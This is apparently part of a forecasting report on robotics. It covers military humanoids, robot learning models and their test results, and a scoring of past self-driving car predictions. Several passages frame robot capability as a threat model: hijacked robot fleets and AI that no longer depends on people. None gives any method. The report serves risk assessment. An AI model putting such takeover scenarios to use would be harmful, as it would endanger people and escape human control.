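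Endurance is a related problem. A tracked vehicle can stop and wait with its motors off, but a standing humanoid usually has to use power to stay upright. Foundation's goal for its second Phantom is six hours of running time. *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026) lists power supply among the basic obstacles for any robot at the front, along with communications and electronic warfare. Wheeled robots therefore face the same problem, though they don't have to spend energy on balance.

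ARX Robotics, which makes military ground robots, is scaling up to 1,800 vehicles a year at a new British plant. That is 180 times the number of Phantoms that Foundation had rolled out by September, and ARX is only one company. Manufacturers produce small aerial drones in the millions.

Low, simple vehicles may also survive longer than humanoids. Parakilas says wheeled and tracked robots have a smaller profile, while a Phantom stands 5 feet 9 inches tall. It walks at 1.7 metres per second, so it would take about ten minutes to cross a kilometre of open ground in view of enemy drones. Baptista notes that many of the drones in Ukraine use AI to help with navigation and targeting. This makes them the most important robot weapons of this war.

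Machines can often do jobs that seem to require hands without having any. While Foundation was filming Phantom with its mortar, Russia was deploying Kurier, a ground system that loads and fires a mortar without human input, according to The Next Web. Military planners can usually redesign a weapon more easily than they can build a robot soldier to operate it.

Ukraine is still interested in humanoids. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, reported the interest in July but expected simpler wheeled machines to win on cost. In September the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who did much to build up Ukraine's use of drones, issued a challenge to achieve the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months. Forecasters can check the outcome around March 2027, though "battlefield result" could mean anything from carrying a box to killing a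 soldier. Success would show that one humanoid had done something useful once, which is little evidence of when an army could field thousands.

Tollast thought that ground robots would struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry. A ruler hoping to hold a capital with machines alone would face the same difficulty.

### The case for legs and hands

The case for humanoids is strongest indoors. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that a robot with two hands and two feet could in theory move around, climb and handle objects. She thought humanoids could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships if their balance, perception and endurance improved. She expected wheeled, tracked or four-legged robots to remain cheaper and easier to field in large numbers for simpler scouting and supply work.

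Pathak applies the usual argument for the human shape to weapons as well as tools. LeBlanc, a former Marine, wants Phantom to handle "any weapon that a human can use", according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Receives Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots for Testing*. An army with large stocks of rifles and explosives would then not have to design robot versions of them. LeBlanc adds that a robot with a heat signature like a person's could confuse the enemy. This could work for a decoy, but it would also attract drones that are hunting for soldiers.

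There is also a humanitarian case for military robots. A robot could go through a door first, sparing a soldier a terrible risk. Pathak told the Wall Street Journal that humanoids could one day walk into a building and go directly to the target, where an army today might bomb the whole building. This could save civilians if the robot can tell them from fighters, which is one of the hardest judgements in war. The robot would also have to be armed. Pathak said in an earlier interview that the first robot in has to be "deadly" because defenders would not reveal themselves to a harmless machine.

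Armies would have a reason to buy humanoids that could reliably clear rooms, even at a high price and even if drones remained better elsewhere on the battlefield. Drones are worst at searching rooms and guarding buildings, which are also the jobs a ruler would most need a robot police force to do. A humanoid that worked well indoors would therefore be a much more important warning sign than another parade or sprint record.

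### Lethal AI without robot soldiers

Maven, a system from the American software company Palantir, helps military staff sort through intelligence and identify targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Many people work on targets at once, so we can't work out from this rate how long anyone spent on each, but it shows how much faster AI can make a bombing campaign.

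One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. AI's role in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

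Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Minab is therefore not a proven case of AI choosing a school as a target, though no inquiry has cleared the software.

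Maven is an unusual case on the four questions. It is used in combat, people direct the weapons, a person is supposed to approve each strike, and it has no robot soldiers. It also shows the limits of asking who decides to fire. If the officials' account of Minab is right, human approval did not prevent the disaster, because the people responsible relied on old information and disregarded warnings.

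### Rules on autonomous weapons

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Next Web describes the Pentagon's main rule, Directive 3000.09, as requiring a human "in the loop" for decisions to kill. Baptista describes a looser standard, under which autonomous weapons must go through legal review and realistic testing, and commanders and operators must exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A commander could exercise such judgement without approving every shot, by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Foundation's promise that a human will always make the lethal decision is therefore stricter than the policy seems to require, and the company could drop it.

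No international treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. About 90 states have called for a new legal instrument to guarantee human control over the use of force, but a minority that includes the United States and Russia has blocked one. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 156 to 5 for negotiations, but its resolutions don't bind governments. A separate group of government experts was due to send its final report to the states in the UN's conventional weapons treaty in November 2026, the last year of its mandate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding ban on weapons that operate without human control by the end of that year, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. Pathak told the same outlet that he saw no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones and ground vehicles. He has a point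 legally, because the dispute is over who controls a weapon, whatever its shape. Because the United States and Russia both oppose a treaty, an estimate should not assume that one will delay autonomous weapons.

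## Judging what today's robots can do

Most public evidence about what robots can do comes from videos that their makers film and edit. A video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show whether the robot can do it reliably or failed many times before that take. Anyone estimating when a large commercial fleet could do harm needs to know how reliable the robots are, because such a fleet has to work in unfamiliar places without a person operating each robot.

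### Reading a demonstration

Judging a robot demonstration starts with finding out who controlled the robot. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, wrote that humanoid companies publish videos of robots handling objects unaided, but that somebody teleoperates the robot whenever they show this in person. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who built humanoids at MIT and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a stake in the argument. A person can also direct a robot with step-by-step instructions, such as "open the air fryer" and then "pick up the sweet potato." A viewer could easily mistake this for full autonomy, because the robot makes its own movements while the person does the planning.

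It also matters whether the place was new to the robot. Humanoids that dance and somersault do so on hard surfaces, and Brooks points out that they have practised for exactly those floors and walls. In mid-2026 he added, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Some kinds of novelty are also harder than others. Handling a new mug in a familiar kitchen is a much easier test than doing a new job in a new kitchen.

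A success rate means little without the number of trials. If a robot succeeds ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be about one in four. The definition of success also matters. Many researchers report "task progress", the share of steps completed, so a robot that stops after putting half the dishes in the sink scores about 50 percent even though it never finishes the job. Long jobs are harder than the rate for a single step suggests. If a robot gets each step right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35 percent of the time.

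Whether anyone would use a robot depends on its speed and endurance. Editors often speed up videos, so viewers need a clock or a figure for successes per hour to compare the robot with a person doing the same job. A slow robot can still be useful if it works all night. Frequent failures are a bigger problem than slowness because somebody has to attend to them. A robot that attempts one task a minute and succeeds 95 percent of the time fails about every 20 minutes, so someone would have to stay nearby all day.

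The last thing to check in a robot video is what happens after a mistake. A robot that drops a sock, notices and picks it up again is far more useful than one that keeps making folding motions with empty hands. If the video cuts away after the mistake, it is reasonable to assume that a person stepped in.

### How a robot model learns

The American company Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind both build vision-language-action models meant to run many kinds of robot. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The company built it by attaching a smaller network that outputs movements to a Google model already trained on images and text, which has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The Google model already contains information about what a fridge or a soup spoon looks like, which would be very expensive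 to collect with robots.

The developers then add demonstrations in which a person steers the robot, recording the camera images, the joint positions and the person's next movement. Training adjusts the network to make that movement more probable when it receives similar images. In most of Physical Intelligence's robots, the trained model plans one second of movement at a time, and the robot carries out 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of it before switching to a newer plan.

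These recordings are scarce, so developers add other data that might help. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used only about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and captioned pictures from the web.

A robot that learns by copying people also copies their mistakes. To address this, Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any errors. When the robot works, its operators ask for quality 5 and no errors. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model trained without these labels worse, while a model trained with them kept improving.

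Simulation lets a robot fail thousands of times without breaking anything. It works well for training robots to walk, and developers also use it to test how robots handle objects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that over 90 percent of the test runs during the model's development took place in a simulator. The team carefully matched the simulator to real scenes but still needed real robots to judge the model's quality.

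In reinforcement learning, the robot practises and the developers reward success. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, ran their robots on real tasks, marked each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes had an expert take over to correct a mistake. They then trained a second network to predict how many steps remained until the task was done. This lets them score any stretch of movement by its "advantage":

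advantage = rewards during the stretch + predicted value after it − predicted value before it

Suppose that each step subtracts one point, and the second network predicts that a fold will take another 200 steps. If it predicts only 120 more after the robot has taken 50, the robot has got 80 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps, so the advantage is 30. The developers label movements as good or bad according to this score, retrain the robot's model on all of them, and then prompt it to produce good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

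Many humanoids also use a separate planning model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a person asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London. The planner checks the weather forecast and sends the movement model an instruction to pack the rain jacket, and the movement model works out how to grasp it.

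### Why walking and dancing came first

A walking robot mostly has to control its own body, and its engineers know the weight and length of every part. A simulator can reproduce that body and a hard floor fairly accurately. Success is easy to score because the robot either stays up or falls. The basic balancing method is more than 50 years old and relies on force sensors in the soles of the feet, which Brooks says all humanoids have. Dancing is even easier in one respect, because the robot can rehearse a fixed sequence.

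Objects are much less predictable. A shirt can crumple in many ways, and whether a jar lid turns or slips depends on small forces at the fingertips, which most robots cannot feel. A backflip is therefore poor evidence that a robot could load a dishwasher, although most people would find the backflip far harder. Brooks's preferred test is a delivery that a nine-year-old could manage. The robot has to climb out of a van with a light package, go up an unfamiliar staircase and work the handle of a drop box. He knew of no convincing demonstration as of mid-2026.

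### Results in unfamiliar rooms

Physical Intelligence has published some of the most useful tests, because it took its robots to places that were not in the training data. In three real homes, Black and colleagues had wheeled robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each job took about two to five minutes, and the robots tried each one ten times. The robots made consistent progress in all three homes, but they were scored on the share of steps completed, so they could earn credit for jobs they didn't finish.

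A related experiment is more informative about the future. The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes. At least for tidying, training on enough different locations largely eliminated the drop in performance in unfamiliar places.

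A year later, Ai and colleagues tested their newer model in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. In 14 scenarios with three to six instructions each, it followed a much higher share of the instructions than its predecessors did. Across the paper's experiments, the model often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at tasks from its training data. For new tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them, the rate was 60 to 80 percent. The researchers admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because the collection of training recordings is so large that it may include something similar.

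In their most striking result, a model that had learned to fold laundry only on smaller, lighter robots folded a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, while ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, also new to folding on those arms, managed 80.6 percent over 30 trials. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better, so it wasn't simply repeating what it had seen. But with 30 trials, a success rate of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 63 to 90 percent. The teleoperators were also working through an awkward machine without practice, and a person folding the shirt by hand would have done better than either they or the model did.

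The model could cook a sweet potato in an air fryer only when a person talked it through the job step by step. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train a planner, which let the robot do such jobs alone about as well as it had with a coach. Teaching a robot this way takes little effort because nobody has to steer its arms.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 1.5 on 230 tasks with three robots, including a humanoid called Apollo. The researchers ran competing models in turn on the same robot, which makes the comparisons fairer, but mainly reported progress scores. Apollo could do some tasks that appeared only in recordings from a different, two-armed robot. The earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table, but Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July, extended control to the whole body (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Next Web's *Google’s new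 AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described this as real progress, but noted that in the company's own figures the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most intricate tasks.

A smaller version of the model runs on the robot itself, and its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports how quickly it learned to control two robots that were new to it. As the hours of training data per task increased, its success rate rose from 6.7 to 53.3 percent on one robot and from 24.4 to 75.6 percent on the other. The previous version reached only 6.7 and 33.3 percent. That is a big improvement in about a year, but the better robot still failed about one time in four.

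All these figures come from companies testing their own models, and most of the robots were arms mounted on a table or a wheeled base. The figures show that robots can now do useful tasks in rooms they have never seen, which was rare before 2025, but not that they are as reliable as an employer would want from a machine working alone. An attacker could accept a much higher failure rate, so robots could become useful as weapons well before they are reliable enough to work as cleaners.

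### Brooks's case against dexterous humanoids

Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts his view with that of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved.

Brooks argues that engineers had to put data into a suitable form before machine learning could achieve its great successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, though people often describe these as cases of simply feeding raw data to a network. He says engineers could do this because people had spent a century or more learning to record and transmit sound, pictures and text. Nobody has done the same for touch, so there is no standard way to record what a hand feels, store it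 and play it back.

Brooks therefore thinks humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data. Tesla and Figure, another American humanoid company, had said they would train their robots largely on video of people doing chores. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when something starts to slip. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

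He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn to choose each action from current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. This part of his argument is now weaker than the rest, because newer systems combine a planner with a movement model, though the planners work mostly from images and language.

The match experiment proves less than it may seem to, because the woman did light the match, and she had relied all her life on the fingertips that had suddenly gone numb. A reader of the essay similarly objected that a machine that never had touch might learn the same job from other signals, such as infrared, ultrasound or vibration. Brooks replied that he had no problem with using those signals and was objecting to the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone. This narrows his claim considerably, since a company could answer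 his objection by adding sensors, though it would still have to find good ones and collect new data with them.

Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that she could not do many kinds of factory work. For example, someone without touch can't pick the right object out of a bag without looking. This is a fair answer to the claim that robots could replace any manual worker, but a weaker one to the claim that they could do a great many jobs.

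The work at Physical Intelligence is a more serious challenge to Brooks's argument. All the robot arms in Ai and colleagues' tests end in parallel-jaw grippers, two flat fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. The model receives camera images and joint positions but no touch data. The robots still made espresso, peeled vegetables, built cardboard boxes and turned a shirt inside out. With good software, robots with crude hands can evidently do more than Brooks's essay suggests.

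He could reply that these jobs need only a pinch grip and a good view. The essay quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that folding a towel needs a precision of only one to three centimetres. Threading a needle or repairing a gearbox needs far more precision. Brooks also expects many useful robots and thinks that in fifteen years many wheeled machines with simple grippers will be sold as "humanoids". So even if he is right about hands, capable robots could still become common. His argument matters most for AI that no longer depends on people, since such an AI would need machines that can repair other machines.

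### The state of robot hands

Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers with the strength and working life that industry needs. Industrial robots commonly use parallel-jaw grippers instead, and the German manufacturer Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds. Suction cups are also common in warehouses, and packaging companies now choose plastics that suction won't tear. Brooks expects dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes for 2040 at the latest.

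Tesla's experience supports him on the hardware. 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that most of the Optimus robot's mechanical design has settled, but the hand is still the hardest part because of its custom gears, its structure and the need for durability. People disagree about whether hands or software will hold robots back longer. Tesla is also short of training data, and plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks repeatedly. That would give it records of success and failure from real contact with objects, which video of people can't supply.

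University groups are working on touch more directly. Brooks praises an MIT group that mounts a robot hand, fitted with touch sensors, on a glove about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, and the wearer feels some resistance through the joints. The sensors record what the robot hand touches while a skilled person guides it. Brooks thinks this captures more than video does, but still far less than a human hand feels.

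### How dangerous is a falling humanoid?

A humanoid that starts to topple uses powerful motors to regain its balance. If it falls anyway, its stiff metal legs can swing fast enough to injure someone badly. Cutting the power doesn't help much, because a balancing robot falls over without it. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid while it walks.

Brooks argues that the danger rises steeply with size. If every length in a robot doubles, its volume and mass rise eightfold (2 × 2 × 2), and so does the energy its motors need to keep it balanced. A small humanoid that seems harmless is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a large one would be. In his January scorecard, he called the danger "roughly cubicly proportional to the weight". That must be a slip, because his own calculation makes the energy proportional to weight, and weight proportional to the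 cube of height.

Even scaling with the cube of height may underestimate the energy of a simple fall, because a robot twice as tall would have eight times the mass and twice as far to fall, giving it 16 times the energy. Real robots are not scaled-up copies of each other, however, and Brooks notes that many makers are building lighter ones. These are safer, but they can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed. Keeping robots apart from people wouldn't work in a home, but a commenter on his essay who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, pointed out that factories can give humanoids separate work areas, as they do with other industrial robots.

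### What has changed since January 2026

Brooks's January scorecard listed 12 reasons to doubt humanoid companies' promises. Four concern basic abilities a robot would need to work for long without people.

| Ability | Brooks's view in January 2026 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical work | None demonstrated | Better models, but Tesla still has to solve AI, reliability and service life before it sells Optimus to other companies |
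| Getting up after a fall | Needs a person | Possible for some robots, but not for Foundation's Phantom MK-1 |
| Battery life | Minutes, not hours | Foundation's goal for its next Phantom is six hours |
| Recharging itself | Not possible | Shown in a demonstration, but not established as routine |

Two of these judgements about what robots "cannot" do were too sweeping when he made them. In 2025, researchers had already taught Unitree's small G1 humanoid to stand up from lying on its back or front. In July of that year, the Chinese company UBTech showed its Walker S2 humanoid changing its own battery at a charging station. Neither demonstration shows that a robot could do either task every day in a cluttered building.

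He was closer to the truth about practical work. The best evidence of useful work in Physical Intelligence's papers comes from robots without legs, including some that assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. Musk said in October that within a month or two there would be a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. Such a video would be much stronger evidence if Tesla also published the number of attempts and how often a person had to help.

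Self-charging matters more for danger than its place on the list suggests, because battery life would no longer limit how long a hijacked fleet could operate. Robots that can change their own batteries could keep going until the charging stations lost power or the robots broke down.

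## Scoring past forecasts for self-driving cars

Most of the forecasts for self-driving cars were wrong, though how wrong depends on exactly what each person promised. Some well-known forecasts can count as true or false depending on how the scorer interprets one word, usually "driverless".

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast means recording who made it and when, the exact claim, its target date and the resolution criterion, then marking it true, false or not yet due. It's best to settle the criterion before checking what happened, because afterwards almost anyone can find a reading that suits their side.

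Ford's forecast of August 2016 was clearly false. Mark Fields, then its chief executive, said that in 2021 the company would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals operating in a commercial ride service. Ford had no such service in 2021, and Argo AI, the self-driving company it part-owned, shut down the following year.

Waymo opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 as it had promised, which Brooks confirmed in January 2026. Waymo also aimed to provide 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI. It will almost certainly miss that target, because on 17 November it was still describing its service as "over half a million" trips a week.

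When a forecast misses its date, the scorer should also record when the event happened, if it did. An event that happens a year late and one that never happens both count as misses, but they have very different implications for the next forecast. If the forecast's wording allows two readings, scoring both is fairer than choosing one.

### Robotaxis in December 2026

Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October, up from six metropolitan areas in February. In November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

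Waymo's service is less evenly spread than the number of cities suggests. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates from September of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver. California accounted for about 357,000 rides a week that month, according to state data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drove in the state that quarter were without a passenger.

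Waymo also opens cities gradually. In early September, it began offering rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to people who had signed up, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). On 14 October, it opened the service to anyone who downloaded the app in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio, according to *From the road* (Waymo, 2026). A scorer could therefore date San Diego's opening to September or October.

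Waymo's cars currently stay off freeways unless a specialist is behind the wheel. The company began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed in late July. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Within days the company filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over people directing traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

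Waymo's overall safety figures are nevertheless very good. Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million miles without a driver, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or worse (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). A car can evidently be safer than people on average and still make mistakes that few sober drivers would make, such as entering a closed lane where people are working.

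Brooks ranks Amazon's Zoox a distant second to Waymo. Its vehicles have no steering wheel, and in January they gave free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied. Zoox had enlarged its San Francisco service area by mid-2026, but Brooks still did not consider the service really available to the public.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla took about a year to remove these safety monitors. In July 2026, the company's head of AI said that its taxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). In August, the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).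 Tesla announced on 3 September that its robotaxi fleet had passed one million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

"Unsupervised" here means no monitor inside the car. Brooks complained in mid-2026 that Tesla's taxis all had a human driver on board or following in a chase car. A person in a chase car is still supervising, so Tesla's unsupervised mileage is weaker evidence than it sounds if chase cars followed for many of those miles.

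Tesla's million miles is also very little. Waymo was driving about 6 million miles a week by late November, according to FutureSearch, so it covered that distance in little more than a day. In California, Waymo reports about six collisions per million miles, counting even the slightest contact. A fleet with the same rate would have about two collisions in 380,000 miles, most of them probably minor, so a record free of "notable" incidents over that distance is only weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safe. The service is growing, but in October Tesla had only 34 cars for its enlarged Houston area (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

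China's services are large too. Baidu, the search company, reported in November 2025 that its Apollo Go taxis had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, a level Waymo had reached that April. Pony.ai, a rival, had nearly 1,000 cars then and aimed to have 3,000 by the end of 2026. These figures are a year old, so they don't show which country is ahead now.

### One service, three verdicts

Suppose someone forecast in 2018 that people in San Francisco would be able to take a driverless taxi by the end of 2026. Whether Waymo's service there makes the forecast true depends on what "driverless" means.

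| Criterion | Waymo's San Francisco service | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No one in the car but passengers | Carries the public with an empty driver's seat | True |
| No human help at all | Remote staff advise cars that get stuck; other workers charge, clean and retrieve them | False |
| Any street in any weather | No freeways without a specialist at the wheel; paused for storms in late November | False |

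Neither forecast judged false should be counted as nearly true. The cars still need help every day, and Waymo has yet to show that it can run a normal service through a snowy winter. Brooks noted in January that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow, though it has since opened in Denver.

The right criterion for scoring a forecast depends on the danger. For an attack with a hijacked fleet, driving with nobody aboard is enough, and Waymo's cars already do that. For AI that no longer depends on people, the test is whether the cars need any human help, and they clearly do. Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

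### Twenty predictions from 2017

For years Brooks has republished a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars by major executives, as of 2017. Eighteen of the predictions were for 2025 or earlier. In January 2026 he wrote that all 18 had missed their dates, some by as much as seven years, and that none had come true since.

The second half of this verdict deserves checking. Carmakers' promises about their own cars, such as Ford's, are false no matter how many taxis Waymo runs, and so are promises that ordinary buyers would own cars that could drive themselves anywhere by 2020. But Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, according to Hong. Anyone who predicted only that a big American city would have a driverless taxi service by then was right, if "driverless" means that nobody is in the driver's seat. Brooks can mark that forecast false only if he decides that a service with remote assistance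 doesn't count as driverless.

Vague forecasts are harder to score. In September 2015 Anthony Foxx, then the US transportation secretary, said he expected driverless cars to be in use all over the world within ten years. Ten years later, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. That is probably too few places to count as "all over the world", but a lenient scorer could reasonably disagree.

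Brooks's chart is strong evidence that executives' public dates for self-driving cars were worthless for predicting when the cars would arrive, but weaker evidence about forecasts in general. Most of these executives had something to sell, and a company attracts more attention by announcing a bold date. The companies were also working on the same problem with similar technology, and each had reason to match its rivals' dates, so the chart's 18 misses represent far fewer than 18 independent mistakes.

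### Musk's promises

Elon Musk has promised self-driving Teslas so often that his record is worth scoring separately. The table gives some of his main dated promises.

| When | Promise | Due | What Tesla had by then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | No such drive | False |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None | False |
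| July 2020 | "Basic functionality" for Level 5 complete | End of 2020 | Driver assistance that a person had to watch | Too vague to score |
| January 2022 | Full self-driving safer than a human | End of 2022 | Driver assistance that a person had to watch | False |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Monitors on customers' rides in Austin; some tests without them | False |
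| January 2025 | A paid service in Austin with no one in the cars | June 2025 | A paid service with a monitor in each car | Half true |
| October 2025 | 500 taxis in Austin | End of 2025 | A revised plan for about 60 | False |

Scoring the entry for 2022 requires judgement. Musk was promising full self-driving, and a car that needs a person to watch the road is not fully self-driving. Tesla could argue, though, that drivers using its software crashed less often than drivers without it.

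Brooks adds that Musk wanted the taxi service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but that it was operating in none of them by then. The plan for 500 cars in Austin lasted about a month. By November Musk was talking about doubling the fleet, which Brooks took to mean 60 cars.

Musk's promise also changed. Many buyers paid in advance for Tesla's software because they expected their own car to earn money as a taxi while they weren't using it. In 2024 Musk presented the Cybercab instead, which reached the roads in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Counting the Cybercab as fulfilling the old promise would give Musk credit for a different product, and the people who paid for the software still can't send their cars out as taxis.

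The January 2025 promise is the most useful for judging future ones. Tesla opened the paid service on time but kept a person in each car, and took about another year to remove most of these people. Musk was therefore about a year late on the difficult part of the promise, whereas his forecast of a million robotaxis is already six years late and far from coming true. His short-range forecasts about a service Tesla is already preparing seem to deserve more trust than his long-range ones, though still not much.

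Tesla's critics have also made forecasts. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that only Waymo and Zoox mattered in the US. The first claim looks weaker now that Tesla has removed monitors in Austin and expanded in Houston, but a few dozen cars in a city are not enough to refute the second.

### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them in public every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by choosing distant dates. Brooks deserves credit mainly because many people in 2018 thought his dates were absurdly late.

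| Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | True, unless Phoenix's suburbs count: Waymo opened there in October 2020 |
| A lane where driverless cars communicate and travel fast and close together | No earlier than 2024 | True |
| Taxi services in ten major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | No earlier than 2025 | True; Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, without the shared use |
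| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Not yet due |
| Taxi service in one major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed |
| Taxi services on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | No earlier than 2035 | Not yet due |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | Not yet due |

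In mid-2026 Brooks marked the 50-city prediction correct, 18 months early. Waymo had operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, and he did not see how it could then multiply the total by five in 2027. But Waymo has since reached 15 cities, so it would need to slightly more than triple its total in 2027, and it has just tripled it in ten months. Brooks will probably still be right, because Waymo would have to add 35 cities, all among the country's 100 biggest, and it lists only 15 more American cities as "up next". Still, this is a good example of why a scorer should wait for the prediction's date.

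The 2032 prediction matters most because it is the clearest case where Brooks may have been too pessimistic. He predicted that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would operate before 2032, even in a restricted area of one major US city. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" by the start of 2025. He doesn't count it because people help the cars remotely and the cars don't stop wherever a passenger wants.

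Brooks's case on remote help depends partly on how often it happens. In January he wrote that people believed it happened "every few miles". The companies would not tell Senator Markey how often it happens, but California's regulator now publishes a partial figure. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote team helped a car at 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, and about four for every 100 rides.

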